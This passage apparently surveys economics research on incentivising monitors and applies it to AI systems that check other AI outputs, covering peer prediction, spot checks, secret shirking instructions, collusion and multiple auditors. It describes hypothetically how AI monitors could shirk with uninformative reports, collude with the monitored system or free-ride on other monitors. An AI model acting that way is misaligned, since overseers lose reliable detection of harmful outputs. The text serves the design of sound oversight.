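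Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which participants reported honestly, and one in which they settled on the easier arrangement of giving uninformative reports.

### Why spot checks can work better alone

A designer can avoid the problem by sometimes comparing reports with a trusted evaluation, such as a teaching assistant's grade. When there is no check, the designer can use peer prediction or give a fixed reward. Gao and colleagues prove that using peer prediction instead of a fixed reward never reduces the number of checks needed if the easy arrangement pays better than honesty when there are no checks and effort is no burden. Under natural conditions, this was true of every peer-prediction mechanism of this general kind they knew of.

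With a fixed reward for unchecked outputs, examining them is worthwhile when

chance of a check × gain in score from examining ≥ cost of effort

In the example, suppose the designer scores agreement with the truth in the same way, subtracting chance agreement. Examining an output raises a checked monitor's score by 0.017 on average. If the effort of examining is equivalent to 0.001 of score, the designer has to check only 6% of outputs to make it worthwhile. If the designer also uses peer prediction to score the unchecked outputs, a monitor does better by following the file-name rule than by being honest until the designer checks 97% of all outputs.

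The gap is this large because peer prediction gives such large rewards for following the file-name rule. Smaller rewards for agreement would narrow it, and removing them would leave only spot checks. Spot checks also give a stronger guarantee, since under them honesty is each monitor's best strategy whatever the other does.

The model suits AI training in one respect, because it treats rewards as free and trusted evaluations as costly. But it assumes the chance of a check doesn't depend on what the monitors report. An inspector could instead focus on outputs where the monitors disagree, an approach Gao and colleagues leave for future work.

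Peer comparison can also work if it ultimately rests on trusted evaluations. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues in which trusted evaluations motivate the top layer of graders and peer prediction motivates the layers below. Honesty is the only equilibrium if the top layer's incentive is strong enough, but the graders must know which layer they are in.

### Secret instructions to misbehave

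In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) proposes a different way to check a monitor. The 2010 working paper of the same title begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the till with each night's bills. Whether she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch or for reporting none, he can earn it without looking. If she pays him a fixed wage, he has no reason to look.

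In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

This resembles planting harmful outputs, but in Rahman's main model the worker creates the test. With probability *m*, the principal, who designs the contract, secretly tells the worker to shirk. The monitor receives 1/*m* for correctly reporting shirking, 1/(1 − *m*) for correctly reporting work, and nothing for a wrong report. If looking costs 1, then on average a monitor who looks earns 2 − 1 = 1, and one who always gives the same report without looking also earns 1. Slightly larger payments make looking the better choice.

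Suppose a developer used this method in a test environment and told the monitored system to produce a harmful output 2% of the time. A correct flag would then earn 50 and a correct pass 1.02. The developer would know the right answer without inspecting the output, and the test cases might look realistic because the system produced them. The monitor would also have reason to flag harm that nobody had requested, as long as it couldn't distinguish it from requested harm.

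The worker needs an incentive too. In Rahman's contract, the worker earns a reward only when the monitor looks and confirms that the work was done. If the monitor looks 10% of the time, the reward must be ten times as large as it would be under constant monitoring.

Rahman shows that monitoring a monitor does not require an endless chain of further monitors. The principal can penalise any change in the monitor's behaviour that affects the reports. A change that never affects them, whatever the worker does, is harmless because the monitor still detects shirking as well as before.

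The contract has two practical limits. First, the payments grow without bound as secret instructions become rarer. If the largest possible reward were 20, the principal would have to request shirking at least 5% of the time. Second, the worker could tell the monitor about the instruction, and the monitor could then collect the reward without looking. The monitor doesn't have to believe such a message, so ignoring it remains an equilibrium, but Rahman acknowledges that the contract is vulnerable to collusion.

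### Collusion

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) shows how collusion can make a supervisor worthless. In the paper's example, a worker makes parts, and an engineer examines a sample and reports how many are faulty. The employer can see only that the parts arrived.

If secret payments are impossible, the employer can give the engineer a fixed salary and base the worker's pay on the engineer's report. The engineer gains nothing by lying, and inspecting the parts takes no effort in this model. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the two will choose whichever report brings them the most money and share the gain. The report then gives the employer no information about the parts, and the employer would do better without an engineer.

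The employer can avoid this outcome if it later observes something that depends on quality, such as customers' complaints, and ties the engineer's pay to it. Tirole also argues that long relationships make collusion easier to enforce, and suggests this is one reason organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts.

The worker might also pay the supervisor not to look at all, which would save the supervisor effort. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility and the cost of supervision to Tirole's model. They find that the employer can ignore such agreements if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost.

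A similar problem can arise between two AI models without any exchange of money. If a developer rewards both the monitor and the monitored system whenever a task finishes without interruption, both receive more reward when the monitor raises no flags. Rewarding them separately removes this shared incentive.

### Scoring agents on reports about one another

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies peer prediction to a setting where the designer doesn't know what AI agents want or can do. Each agent reports its *type*, which includes its goals, abilities and beliefs. The designer scores this report as a forecast of the other agents' reports.

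In monitoring terms, half of the outputs in their two-agent example are harmful, and both monitors see a warning sign in each of these. In each harmless output, only one monitor sees a warning sign, and it is equally likely to be either one. Both monitors would rather stop every output, but the designer wants to stop only the harmful ones.

A monitor that sees a sign should assign probability 2/3 to the other monitor seeing one, while a monitor that sees none can be certain that the other sees one. The designer scores these forecasts with a quadratic rule.

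| | Average score from honesty | Average score from lying |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor sees a sign | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| Monitor sees no sign | 1 | 7/9 |

In both cases, a monitor gains 2/9 by reporting honestly. The two reports together reveal whether the output is harmful. The reward also subtracts whatever a monitor would gain from stopping the output and imposes an infinite penalty for disobeying the designer's instruction.

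Bergemann and colleagues prove that a reward of this form can produce any behaviour the agents are capable of, as long as no two types have the same beliefs about the others. The designer must multiply the score by at least *M*/δ, where *M* is an upper bound on what an agent can gain privately by misreporting, and δ is the smallest squared distance between two types' beliefs. In the example, δ is 2/9. If two types' forecasts differed by one percentage point, δ would be 0.0002, and the multiplier would have to be at least 5,000*M*. The result therefore assumes that rewards are free and unlimited. The designer must also know what each type believes.

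The proof shows that honesty is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one. In the example, one monitor could always report a sign while the other never did. Neither would gain by changing its reports, and the designer would let every output through. Bergemann and colleagues leave ruling out unwanted equilibria for future work.

Some evidence suggests that peer scoring can work on language models. Qiu and colleagues (2026) used peer scores to rank pairs of answers, then trained models on those rankings. The training recovered most of the accuracy the models had lost when they were trained to deceive.

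Inspection costs play no role in the theoretical result. The agents also have their information from the start, so the reward doesn't have to motivate anyone to examine an output.

### A weak monitor with a menu of rewards

In another example, Bergemann and colleagues study a weak monitor that regulates a stronger system. The right action is a number between 0 and 1 that only the strong system learns. The system's preferred action differs from the right one by a bias *b*, which the monitor observes, and the monitor's preferred action differs by a bias *w*. Each party's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the one it prefers.

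The table applies their formulas to a monitor with a bias of 0.1.

| What the monitor may choose | Human's loss if *b* = 0.3 | Human's loss if *b* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the system, or impose an action of 0.5 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Limit the system's permitted actions | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| Set any reward for the system | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Pick a reward from a designed menu | 0 | 0 |

A monitor that can set any reward replaces the system's bias with its own. This helps if the system is more biased than the monitor, but makes things worse if the system has no bias. The menu removes both the system's bias and the monitor's.

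The menu contains one reward schedule for each bias *b̂* that the system might have. For actions *a* between 0 and 1, the reward is −2*b̂a*, which exactly cancels a bias of *b̂*. The menu also permits two extreme actions, *ā* and 1 − *ā*, with these rewards:

- (*ā* − 1)² − 2*āb̂* for *ā*
- (*ā* − 1)² − 2(1 − *ā*)*b̂* for 1 − *ā*

Every other action carries an infinite penalty. If the monitor picks the schedule for the system's true bias, the system takes the right action. If the monitor understates the bias, the system jumps to *ā* when the right action is close to 1. If it overstates the bias, the system jumps to 1 − *ā* when the right action is close to 0.

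Suppose *ā* is 1.8 and the system's bias is 0.3. The monitor would like to leave the system with a bias of 0.1, so it might pick the schedule for 0.2, but it does better with the schedule for 0.3. Under the schedule for 0.2, the system would choose 1.8 whenever the right action was above 0.9, and the monitor's loss would rise from 0.010 to 0.056.

The designer needs to know only an upper limit *w̄* on the size of the monitor's bias, and must set *ā* above 1 + *w̄* + √(*w̄*² + 2*w̄*). If *w̄* is 0.1, *ā* must be above about 1.56.

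This construction also depends on free rewards and infinite penalties, and on a monitor that observes the system's bias exactly and at no cost. If the monitor misjudged the bias by 0.05, the system would take an extreme action 5% of the time and the human's loss would be 0.036. The loss from the same mistake would be at most 0.023 if the monitor could set any reward. The threat has no effect on a monitor that doesn't care what the system does. Like the peer-scoring example, the model has no inspection cost, so it doesn't show whether the menu would save an inspector any work.

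### Competing for an inspector's attention

Jain and Whitmeyer (2020), in *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, model two senders who each decide how much to reveal about their own product to a receiver who finds attention costly and chooses one of the products. They find that if attention costs are high enough, there is an equilibrium in which the senders provide as much information as the receiver would choose to take in, whereas a single sender would hold some back.

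In an invented example, each of two products has a 50% chance of being good, and learning takes the receiver effort equal to the squared change in their belief. The receiver does best to study one product until they think it is either 25% or 75% likely to be good. They take it if they reach 75%, and otherwise take the other one without studying it. If the first sender reveals too little, the receiver can learn just as much from the second, so holding information back doesn't improve the first sender's chance of being chosen.

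When attention takes little or no effort, full disclosure is not an equilibrium. The result also concerns senders who describe separate products, so it applies better to an inspector choosing between two systems' answers than to one reading two monitors' reports on the same output.

### Several auditors

With more auditors, the designer must also decide how many flags should trigger an inspection. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that their framework could require at least *k* flags, but they don't test this. The table shows results for different values of *k* with three monitors that have the same error rates as before. The last column covers the case where all three give the same answer half of the time because they share their mistakes.

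| Flags needed | Harmful outputs caught | False alarms | Inspector's cost, independent errors | Inspector's cost, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.9 | 1,412 | 7,570 | 5,750 |
| Two | 97.2 | 72 | 1,125 | 2,525 |
| Three | 72.9 | 1 | 2,735 | 3,500 |

The figures for catches and false alarms are for independent errors. Requiring two flags is best whether errors are independent or shared, but shared errors more than double its cost. Three copies of one model could share nearly all their errors, and would then be little better than one monitor. A developer can use planted cases to measure how much the monitors' errors overlap. If two monitors each miss 10% of these cases and their errors are independent, both should miss the same case only 1% of the time.

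Agarwal and colleagues also warn of *free-riding*, in which each auditor leaves the work to the others. With the rewards used earlier, a single monitor gained 0.19 on average by examining an output perfectly. If the designer instead rewards a team whenever any member catches the harm, and one monitor already catches 90% of it, a second monitor gains only 0.019 by examining the output.

Rewarding each monitor for its own catches restores the incentive, but it also rewards several monitors for reporting the same problem. If each flag opens a separate inspection, the inspector may repeat work. Agarwal and colleagues propose rewarding complaints that contribute to a correct verdict and penalising unnecessary ones, though they acknowledge it may be hard to tell which complaints were informative.

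False alarms can also spread if monitors see each other's flags. In the 10,000-output example, a flag from the first monitor raises the chance of harm from 1% to 15.4%, which is above the 5% threshold for flagging. A second monitor that sees this flag gains by flagging the output too, without examining it. If it examined the output and found nothing suspicious, the chance of harm would fall to 1.9%, and it would do better not to flag. Hiding each monitor's flags from the others until all have reported prevents this copying.
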